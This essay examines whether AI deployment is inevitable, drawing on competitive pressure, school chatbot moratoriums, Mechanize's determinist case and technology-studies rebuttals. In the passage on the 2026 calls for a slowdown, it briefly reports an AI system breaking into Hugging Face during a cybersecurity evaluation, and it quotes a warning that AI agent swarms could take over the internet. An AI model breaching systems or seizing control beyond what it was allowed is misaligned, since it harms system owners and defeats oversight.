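# Competitive Pressure, the Inevitability of AI Deployment, and What Civil Society Can Influence

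## What is claimed when people call AI inevitable

The inevitability claim is that somebody will build or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) whatever any particular person, company or state chooses. Those who make it usually point to competition, arguing that a company that holds back will lose customers to a rival and a country that holds back will fall behind its adversaries. Deploying an AI system means putting it into use by releasing it to the public, selling it to customers or running it inside an organisation.

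In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Eisikovits collects versions of the claim from several fields. Advocates tell businesses that they will fall behind without generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. They tell teachers that students who cannot use it will struggle to find work, and governments that China and Russia are already developing AI weapons. Eisikovits thinks the argument is misleading, partly because people who earn their living from the technology benefit when others believe it is unavoidable. But he accepts that it has real force in national security, where the stakes can be high.

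*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that people who agree on little else assume AI is inevitable: campaigners who fear human extinction, accelerationists who reject regulation, and some critical scholars who think reform futile. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) examines an October 2025 video lecture in which US senator Bernie Sanders said everybody agrees that AI will transform the country. He then proposed a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy to change how the transformation turns out. So he treats the technology's arrival as settled and its consequences as open, a coherent view that the word "inevitable" obscures.

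### Four claims under one word

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of the following:

- that somebody will invent a given capability;
- that organisations and the public will put it to wide use;
- that this will happen at a given speed and with a given level of care, such as the amount of testing before release;
- that the technology will take a given form in given places.

The claim about invention is the oldest. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who asserted in 1983 that machine intelligence would bring a "singularity", after which human affairs would be unrecognizable. Vinge was more certain of this outcome than of the technical route to it. Ten years later he added a social reason, which was that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do whatever it took to build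 them first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended a more cautious version, in which the outcome is likely provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Neither version determines how much testing is done before a release, or how a school or hospital uses the product.

Arguments about AI often ignore that gap. Prospect describes a pattern in which people see that a future full of AI is possible, conclude that it is inevitable, and never ask whether they want it.

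Chatbots in schools are a good test of the claim that AI is inevitable, because the capability clearly exists. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, any pupil with an internet connection has been able to get a passable essay in seconds, and no school board could reverse that.

Whether schools would deploy chatbots was a separate question, and the answer has changed twice. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. By May New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. In 2024 an observer could reasonably have cited the episode as proof that resistance fails. Then, in March 2026, New York proposed guidelines that left most decisions about pupils'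 use to individual teachers. Parents objected strongly, and the city shelved the draft. On 2 September it announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to the eighth grade (roughly age 14). *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) states that the policy affects nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the city's enrolment. Mayor Zohran Mamdani accused the technology industry of wanting people to believe that AI-powered early education is "not only inevitable, but necessary". Los Angeles announced its own one-year moratorium the same day, covering an estimated 378,000 students. Until then, K-12 Dive reports, students there aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing a digital citizenship course.

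These decisions show that schools do not have to deploy chatbots. They are weaker evidence that restraint will last, because both moratoriums run for a single school year and most American districts have avoided bans. Bans are also hard to enforce. Walker (2026), in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*, notes that Google's Gemini can appear when pupils run an ordinary search on a school laptop, and Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, thinks switching off generative AI across a district may be impossible. School authorities also have much less control over what pupils do at home than over what the schools buy and teach with.

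Estonia started from that last point. Apolitical reports that pupils were already using AI so widely that a ban was not credible, so the government chose to shape the use instead. It still had to decide how quickly and carefully to proceed. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* describes a programme called AI Leap, which would start with 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades in September 2025 and add 38,000 students a year later. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomised trial of learning outcomes with about 20,000 Estonian students. OpenAI supplies the chatbot and has an interest in the result, but most school systems do less testing than this before they buy software.

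The form of the technology also varies. Standard chatbots try to give the fullest answer they can. AI Leap developed an application that instead asks the student questions and withholds the answer, and piloted it in ten high schools in late 2025. New York has banned companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in every grade, but it lets teachers use AI to plan lessons and makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities. In the city's pilot high-school classes, students may use a reading tool called Quill for at most 15 minutes a week.

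The form AI tools take is also under competitive pressure. The e-Governance Academy in Estonia points out that, under the country's design, a student has little reason to pick the tool that makes learning harder when another gives the answer at once. Pupils in the pilot said they enjoyed and trusted the questioning version more, which is encouraging, but a two-month pilot cannot show which one they will use when a deadline is close.

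### Determinism and race dynamics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must largely adapt to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes and rejects a strong form, in which technology also determines how society changes. Softer forms allow that social conditions affect how people adopt a technology and how it affects them. Most academic specialists prefer a rival view, the social shaping of technology, which holds that social groups, institutions and interests influence which designs people build and which survive. Outside universities, people still usually talk about AI in determinist terms, a habit the essay in *Technology and Society* criticizes.

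A determinist can argue from competition without believing that machines have a will of their own. If armies and firms that adopt a stronger technology defeat or outsell those that refuse it, then over time adoption becomes the norm, whatever anyone would have preferred. This argument overlaps with race dynamics, in which each rival moves faster, or takes more risk, because it expects the others to do so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players of a simplified race game were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Fisher and Severini add that belief can intensify the race, because anyone convinced that transformative AI is coming has a strong reason to get there first.

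The pressure acts at three levels, and they call for different remedies.

Companies that build AI compete with one another for customers, investment and staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described this competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. One contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when they knew that serious harm was probable. Some businesses acknowledge this pressure, at least on others. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a warning from the information company Wolters Kluwer that some vendors may "cut corners or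 skip steps" to stay competitive. The warning comes from an e-book about making AI reliable, so it also serves partly as advertising.

Organisations that adopt AI feel a different pressure. They worry about looking outdated to customers, parents or future employers, and are rarely racing to invent anything. Western University's *Countering Technological Somnambulism through AI-Awareness* describes schools and universities rushing to teach AI skills for fear of "being left behind", and warns that the rush leaves no time to ask whether a given tool is any good. This demand also rewards the companies that release products first.

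States compete both to build the most capable general-purpose AI models and to get developers elsewhere to adopt them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, observes that Washington is racing China in the first contest while neglecting the second. Small countries also feel competitive pressure, and AI Leap lists Estonia's international competitiveness among its reasons for putting chatbots in classrooms. The rivalry between the great powers is the hardest to ease. A government can sometimes use regulation to stop its own companies from lowering safety standards to keep up with rivals, but as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, this is much harder to do between states. A school board in New York can therefore resist the pressure to adopt AI without slowing the race between laboratories or between Washington and Beijing.

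### From ChatGPT to the calls for a slower pace

The current argument over inevitability dates from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but they continued. Late that May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that named AI as an extinction risk. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, who had just left Google. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded with proposals for global governance.

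Claims that AI was inevitable continued as development went on. In a January 2026 essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of a coming "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Attitudes in the laboratories shifted that summer. An AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced his company to pause its training. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026).

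In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

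Endorsing a slowdown does not make one happen. Amodei also did not necessarily contradict in September what he had written in January, since a person can believe that powerful AI is certain to arrive and still think that people can choose how fast it arrives.

### Where the disagreement lies

The extent to which AI is inevitable matters most to people who want to change the outcome but own none of the companies, such as members of civil society organisations. These are non-profit bodies independent of government and business, including charities, campaign groups, trade unions and faith groups. The AI Moratorium Coalition in New York, which brings together organisations of teachers, students and parents, campaigned for a complete halt to AI in the city's classrooms. That campaign could make a difference only if the deployment of AI is not inevitable, even if its invention is.

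Four positions dominate the debate. Determinists, such as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil in *The future of AI is already written* (2025), hold that physical constraints and economic incentives fix the course of technology, so bans can only delay it. Scholars of technology studies answer that people constantly choose among possible designs and uses, and that the winning design looks inevitable only afterwards. Political economists trace competitive pressure to investors and dominant firms. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, sides with them and examines the narratives that make AI's current path seem inevitable. Game theorists and many people who work on AI safety believe that rivals race because none can trust the others to stop, and that a verifiable agreement would remove much of the reason to race.

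Much of this dispute is about values and how to read history, but it also involves three questions of fact. Does competition cause companies to release AI systems too early or in poor condition? Have societies ever held back a technology that promised large profits, and for how long? Can companies and states that distrust one another slow down together? Determinists would have a strong practical case if no society had managed such restraint and no rivals could agree, even if their theory of history were wrong. If verified agreements can work, governments and companies may be able to remove the pressure to race, even if that pressure is real.

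## The case that AI deployment is inevitable

The fullest recent statement of the determinist case is an essay by Barnett and colleagues, who have a financial interest in it. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy and sells AI laboratories simulated tasks for training their models. The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. The company benefits if talented people believe the work will go ahead with or without them, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

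In their essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers don't have the choice many think they have between building AI tools that help people do their jobs and building agents that do the jobs alone. They say that inventions depend on earlier inventions and appear soon after those are in place, and that societies that have never met arrive at the same tools. In their view, governments manage to hold back a technology only where an alternative works almost as well, and full automation has no such alternative. They conclude that bans can only delay full automation.

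### Inventions and their prerequisites

Nobody could have built a telescope before somebody learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call the web of such dependencies a "tech tree" and say that people discover it rather than design it. The image comes from games. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* repeats the story that Sid Meier based the tree in his video game *Civilization* on cursory research, planning to replace it with the real one later, but kept it because it was fun to play.

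Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephone designs. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, and that order helped to decide who got the patent. Without Bell, someone else would have held the patent, but the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time.

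Parallel inventions are common. *Progression of the Inevitable*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, cites two historians who list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Kelly (2010) quotes an older catalogue of parallel inventions, which lists five men who claimed to have invented the steamboat and at least six who claimed the electric railway. Barnett and colleagues extend the pattern to AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

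The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, had made a more guarded version of this argument. Besides simultaneous invention, he saw two other signs that technology follows a sequence. First, it seldom leaps ahead. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Second, he thought many scientists would be willing to forecast in general terms what technology could do in 25 or even 50 years, which would be odd if inventions arrived at random.

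Heilbroner also gave two reasons to expect a sequence. A society cannot apply knowledge it lacks or build what its workshops cannot make. A steam engine, for example, needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting a piston to one. Other industries must then adapt their products and processes before a new machine becomes a working technology. Heilbroner claimed only that these points made the idea of a sequence plausible enough to investigate.

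Lists of simultaneous inventions are biased because they contain only things that people did invent. A device that was feasible for a thousand years but occurred to nobody would not appear on them. Long delays also occur after an invention. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, but steam did not drive a mill until the modern era. Heilbroner argues that Hero's contemporaries lacked the metalworking to make it more than an expensive toy. He may well be right, but a determinist can explain any delay by pointing to a missing prerequisite. Kelly concedes that conclusive proof would require rerunning history and watching the same inventions arrive in roughly the same order.

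In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, considers that thought experiment and thinks the timing, order and details of technology would vary widely between runs. Inventors mostly combine existing ideas, so the number of possible technologies is enormous, and inventors explore them haphazardly. A few designs get an early lead, often by luck, and then attract further work because they are ahead. Economists call this path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. Clancy still expects the major paradigms to appear eventually, since useful designs may be few, people can discover nature's regularities by many routes, and inventors can look ahead, which biological evolution cannot.

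In *Technocalvinism*, Drago also disputes that the order of invention is entirely fixed. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users, so he too has a commercial interest. He accepts that the internet had to come after industrialisation, but sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. He adds that particular decisions brought modern AI forward. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Wealthy donors backed OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed.

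The evidence supports the first premise's claims that inventions depend on earlier ones and that most inventors are replaceable. It does not support the claims that inventions arrive in a fixed order or soon after they become possible. In AI the order could matter a great deal, because it determines whether people have reliable ways to test and contain a powerful system before they have the system.

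### Convergence between separate societies

Hall and Héroult had never met, but they drew on the same European and American chemistry. Barnett and colleagues use Mexico in 1519 to show that different cultures develop the same tools independently. The Aztecs and the Spaniards who arrived with Hernán Cortés came from societies that had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Both societies had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately and work in much the same way.

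The wheel is a poor choice among their examples of convergence. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, as Drago points out. He doubts the usual explanation, that they had no suitable draught animals, because a person can push a wheelbarrow. The Maya built paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long, and carried goods along them without carts. The Incas did have llamas, but loaded them instead of hitching them to anything. Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, adds that the Incas had no markets either, and that no South American civilisation invented graphical writing in more than 10,000 years; Inca record-keepers used knotted cords.

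A determinist can reply that these societies would have adopted the technologies eventually. Drago objects that nothing could ever refute that claim, and that Mexico's later use of the wheel shows only that technologies spread. Another reply is that such societies were not technological civilisations in the full sense, and so are weak evidence. In *No True Scotland*, Maas finds no version of this second reply that works. If a civilisation is defined as a society with monuments, roads and an army, then it is true by definition that all civilisations converge on having them.

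Lasting works of art can't be the test either, because their survival depends on the material. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down. Resilience also fails as a test, since powerful states sometimes fell to peoples with simpler equipment.

The most serious version of the argument counts only the societies and techniques that led towards the industrial revolution. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused it. Mining techniques mattered most if the decisive cause was cheap coal, or printing if it was the exchange of ideas. Until historians settle that, nobody can say which earlier choices didn't lead towards the industrial revolution.

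In later work that Maas quotes, Heilbroner suggested a better reason to discount early societies. He wrote that under capitalism an "economic force field" guides the use of technology, so its path is easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas responds that premodern societies were hardly static. That is true, but Heilbroner's point is about the pressure to adopt what works, and a society can change a great deal with little of that pressure.

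The early cases refute the strong claim that people everywhere develop the same things in the same way. They are much weaker evidence that AI companies will take different paths. The Incas could do without the cart partly because no neighbour was using one against them, whereas AI laboratories read the same research, hire one another's staff and watch one another's releases.

### How competition could make adoption unavoidable

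A determinist needs a mechanism to explain why people end up using a technology they dislike, since prerequisites explain only why it becomes possible. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed one in 2015. He treated technological determinism as a family of claims. Some concern how far technology develops independently of anyone's intentions, others concern how far it shapes the society that uses it, and a person can accept one kind and reject the other.

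Dafoe called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Groups respond to a new technology in different ways, and competition selects among them, because those that refuse to copy the most successful users lose land, trade or people to those users. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled a well-known objection to determinism, that technology only opens a door, and replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

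Dafoe presented this as one case of a broader theory in which societies try many arrangements and their surroundings select among them. The outcome looks determined when war and trade drive the selection, but the wishes of users, professions or governments may drive it instead, and then the outcome looks like a social choice. Dafoe therefore thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending largely on the scale at which they look. Competition has time to eliminate societies that refuse an effective technology over centuries and across continents, but often not over a few years in one city or industry, where local decisions can stand.

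*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, observes that the Amish have kept out much of modern technology despite every incentive to adopt it. It suggests that in a feudal age, stronger neighbours would have conquered a less efficient society. The Amish can remain less productive because they live inside a state that protects them. New York's one-year moratorium on classroom chatbots is similarly protected, because no rival school system will take over the city's schools in the meantime, although some parents may move their children elsewhere.

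How long a society can refuse a technology depends on how quickly those who adopt it benefit. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring such rapid growth that any nation refusing it will soon fall far behind. If they are right, competitive selection that once took centuries could take a decade or less, and nations would be able to hold out for less time. Whether AI will have that effect is a question about economics and engineering that can't be settled by pointing to simultaneous inventions in the nineteenth century.

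Competition also favours only the uses of AI that help a group compete. Rivalry between states gives an army a strong reason to acquire an AI system it needs for defence, but it does not settle whether twelve-year-olds should be given chatbots. Even for military systems, competition may favour reliability over fast deployment, because a weapon that fails in use gives no advantage.

The mechanism also assumes that rivals will keep competing with no authority above them. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* calls this a major hole in Mechanize's argument. Kulveit concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now, but says its ability to act together could grow, and that a civilisation acting with intent could choose which technologies to pursue. Heilbroner reached a similar conclusion in 1967. He described determinism as a problem of a particular period, in which technical change had been unleashed while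 the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He thought it would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it did then.

Even strong pressure to adopt a technology does not determine what kind of society results. Heilbroner argued that machines shape work. The steam-mill needed managers, and it needed workers to come to a factory and keep its hours, which home craftsmen had never had to do. But the Soviet Union ran similar machines under a different political system. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", borrowing the philosopher William James's phrase. He thought the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats but would not determine whether capitalists or commissars employed them.

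### Technologies without a substitute

Barnett and colleagues respond to the objection that people have restrained technologies before by arguing that restraint is easy when a substitute exists. Other fuels can replace nuclear power, but nothing can replace nuclear weapons. Cloning has no substitute either, but they argue that it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. They also cite failed attempts at restraint, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American attempt to limit strong encryption in the 1990s. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

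Drago points out that this claim is narrower than their original one, which was that inventions appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist. The claim now covers only decisive technologies. He also suspects that the rule is circular, because anyone can say after the fact that an abandoned technology cannot have been decisive. Determinists can avoid the circularity by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as Barnett and colleagues do with full automation. The historical cases they use to support the rule are more open to this objection.

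People can also create substitutes. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments subsidised renewable energy while it was still uneconomic, manufacturers learned to make it more cheaply as they produced more, and by Drago's account it now competes on cost. A technology that has no substitute today may therefore have one later. The comparison is limited, however, because solar panels gave buyers the same electricity from a different source, while a substitute for full automation would have to satisfy employers who want to stop paying wages.

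Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers for a while and then replace them in nearly every job. Their last premise illustrates this with cleaning. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. A robot that cleans without help doesn't need anyone there, so a manufacturer can build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms.

Drago thinks AI that assists people might keep up. Workers threatened with replacement will want tools that keep them employable, and the makers of those tools will have more customers to learn from, because such workers far outnumber the companies automating jobs. He also proposes systems that are superhuman in one narrow field, and agents that use an individual's knowledge on that person's behalf. He admits he cannot guarantee any of this. Part of his case relied on autonomous agents being clumsy in 2025, and they have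 improved greatly since. Timing is also a problem, by his own account, because people who have already lost their incomes cannot pay for tools.

The cleaning example is convincing for work in which only the output counts, but in much work other things matter too. Patients may want a doctor who is answerable for a decision, and the law may require one. Professions can defend such rules for a long time, sometimes doing the public great harm. *Water Above the Ocean* expects the American Medical Association to fight hard to reserve work for doctors, and the Teamsters union to resist self-driving cars that would save lives.

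The last premise therefore holds up as a forecast about much of the economy in the long run, but not about each particular use of AI. Full automation may have no substitute as a source of growth, but a chatbot in a seventh-grade classroom has obvious ones, such as a teacher and a book. By Mechanize's own rule, a school board should find it fairly easy to do without the chatbot. Barnett and colleagues also allow, in passing, that "delaying or regulating" a transformative technology may be possible. Anyone who cares more about the next ten years than the next two hundred could accept their whole theory and still have plenty to campaign for.

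### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Barnett and colleagues conclude that, because automation is inevitable, the only real choice is whether to speed it up or wait for others to start it. This is a form of the replacement argument, in which a company reasons that if it holds back, a rival will do what it would have done, so holding back achieves nothing and going ahead does no harm. A person can make this argument without believing in determinism, and *Water Above the Ocean* accepts determinism but rejects the argument.

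The argument that "someone else will" deploy a system anyway works only if the rival is as capable as the laboratory that steps aside, as fast, and no more careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory would release a system in January, with a 4 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and that its nearest rival could release an equivalent in July. If the laboratory stays out, the world gains six months to prepare. Staying out also halves the risk if the rival's release has a 2 per cent chance of causing such an accident, but doubles it if the chance is 8 per cent, in which case going ahead may be safer. So even when someone else will deploy the system, the laboratory's decision can still make a large difference.

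The history of simultaneous invention supports the claim that rivals are equally able, at least in famous cases such as the telephone. The AI labour market suggests otherwise. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he turned it down, reportedly added another 500 million. Companies do not offer that much to people they can easily replace. A few such researchers could slow a project by leaving, though the delay would be short if rivals already knew how to do the same work.

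Drago goes further and accuses Mechanize of inconsistency, since a company that thought automation inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. He compares the company to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. The charge does not quite succeed, because Barnett and colleagues hold that automation is inevitable but that its timing is not fixed. They advertise for engineers to "accelerate the inevitable". But if they reply this way, they can no longer claim that rivals are equally fast. If Mechanize's engineers make automation arrive sooner, they make a difference, and so does anyone who declines the job.

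Whether the difference is good depends on what people do with the time. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that speeding up leaves society less time to adapt and raises every risk of the transition. It compares the transition to the end of the British Empire, which it also describes as inevitable. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. The paper acknowledges that delay also has victims, including children whom earlier advances might have saved.

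Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable, because they hope it will bring medical cures, much longer lives and an end to chronic pain. But Drago points out that earlier in 2025 Barnett had put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. Mechanize later argued in a post that redistribution would spread the wealth widely. Governments would need time to arrange that, and a company that accelerates automation leaves them less of it.

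Safety-minded developers argue that they should build powerful AI first because otherwise a more reckless rival will. This is stronger than the plain replacement argument because it claims that their participation does some good, not just that it is excusable. But the argument holds only if the careful company stays careful under pressure and its entry doesn't make the others rush. The race experiment described earlier makes the second condition doubtful, since a strong new competitor puts everyone else further behind.

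The replacement argument also becomes weaker as more companies make it. A laboratory with several close rivals can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, but the laboratories cannot say this as a group, because each is the "someone else" the others have in mind. The four largest laboratories, which all endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, had each relied on the other three as its excuse.

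The argument that AI deployment is inevitable is weakest when buyers make it. If one laboratory declines to build a model, another can sell a similar one to the same customers. But if New York's schools decline to use chatbots in class, Chicago's schools cannot use them in New York's place.

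## The case from technology studies that the path is chosen

Barnett and colleagues start with successful inventions and ask what made them possible. Sociologists and historians of technology also study the designs that lost, and ask who preferred them and why they disappeared. These scholars argue that several designs are usually technically workable, and that buyers, makers, officials and critics determine which one survives.

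The best-known demonstration is a 1984 study of the bicycle by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Their approach, called the social construction of technology, requires researchers to explain successful and failed designs in the same way. "It worked better" therefore cannot count as the reason a design won, because people first had to agree on what working meant.

### How the bicycle got its shape

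In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn, and some wheels were about five feet tall. The rider sat almost directly above the axle and could easily pitch over the handlebars.

Pinch and Bijker began by identifying the relevant social groups, meaning groups of people who saw the object in the same way. Athletic young men with money liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older men thought it was dangerous, and a woman in a long skirt could hardly mount it. Bijker later described it as two machines, a "Macho Machine" and an "Unsafe Machine". People who hated cyclists were also a relevant group, although they never bought a bicycle.

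The next step was to list each group's problems and the proposed solutions. Makers tried to improve safety by moving the saddle back, by shrinking the front wheel and adding levers, by putting the small wheel in front, and by building tricycles. In 1879 Harry Lawson designed a bicycle with lower wheels and a chain-driven rear wheel, much like a modern bicycle, but it sold poorly. Some problems had social as well as technical solutions. For example, women could wear something other than long skirts if other people would tolerate it.

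Finally, Pinch and Bijker looked for the point at which the argument ended, which they called closure. John Boyd Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not much mind vibration, and many people found the fat tyres ridiculous. Then riders who used the tyres began to win races, and racers adopted them for speed. By 1898, 19 years after Lawson's design, people understood without explanation that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a diamond frame, air tyres and a chain to the rear wheel.

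The cycling historian Nick Clayton complained in 2002 that the study relied on poor secondary histories. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that a researcher who maps the groups in a dispute will miss people who had no say in it. Pupils, for instance, mostly use whatever software adults buy for them. Even so, the case shows that several designs competed seriously for years while people disagreed about what made a good bicycle, but it does not show that another design could have held the market for long.

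### How early choices harden

Path dependence can then keep a winning design in place, whether or not it was the best. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. British companies fought a "gauge war" until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them standard. After that, a railway with a better gauge would still have had to unload its freight wherever it met another line.

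The historian Thomas Hughes called a broader version of this process technological momentum. A young technology is open to influence because few people depend on it. As it grows, it gains factories, suppliers, specialists and people whose careers depend on it, and by then it shapes society more than society shapes it. Hughes's early example was the German chemical company BASF, which built huge high-pressure plants during the First World War to make nitrogen compounds. After the war, it had costly equipment and skilled engineers with too little to do, so it used the same techniques to make methanol and then petrol from coal.

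Hughes meant momentum as a compromise between social construction, which he thought described young systems well, and determinism, which he thought described mature ones. He also thought people could redirect a mature system by changing several parts of it together, as when the oil shocks and environmental laws of the 1970s redirected American carmaking.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for governments. While a technology is new, they can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply after a mistake, and to keep alternatives available.

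### Choices still open in generative AI

Generative AI already has some momentum in Hughes's sense, but people still disagree about its basic form. One disagreement is over whether to build it to assist workers or to replace them, a choice Barnett and colleagues think engineers do not really have. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, call that kind of view an "implicit technological determinism" and say that AI, like any technology, can develop in different directions. They attribute the industry's preference for automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. The field also has an older tradition, human-computer interaction, of designing machines to work with people. Unger and Narayanan do not oppose automation in general, and they accept that some of its opponents are protecting narrow interests.

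How people measure success affects which design wins, as it did with the air tyre. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $900 and without further human guidance. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods almost unaided. In demonstrations like this one, a system succeeds by working without people. A test of how much a nurse or programmer achieves with a system would favour a different product, and hospitals, unions and public buyers could commission such tests.

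Developers also disagree about who should control a model after its release. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published weights for others to download, while OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and sold access to the model instead.

Closed and open weights each make a different kind of mistake hard to correct. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can repair or withdraw it, though outsiders must trust it to do so. Nobody can recall published weights, but outsiders can study an open model, alter it, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible therefore favours closed weights for a model that might be dangerous, and open weights where the main worry is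 dependence on one supplier.

Less visible decisions can last too. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses the term "foundational imprints" for early choices about training data and rules that leave traces in a model's behaviour and perhaps in its successors. Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, which is consistent with China's content rules. Elon Musk's company xAI has promoted its chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". These are choices, and rival companies and governments have made them differently.

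### Predictions that help to fulfil themselves

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a sound bank can collapse when its customers, believing it will fail, rush to withdraw their money. Fisher and Severini apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task. They argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

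They also ask where the belief comes from. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, and find that the two camps disagree more about history than about computers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-curve, but he thinks each new technology takes over from the last, so overall progress stays exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that overall progress is probably an S-curve too, and that we are in the middle of it. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the record so far cannot easily show who is right. Modis's own method has also failed. In 2005 he used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90.

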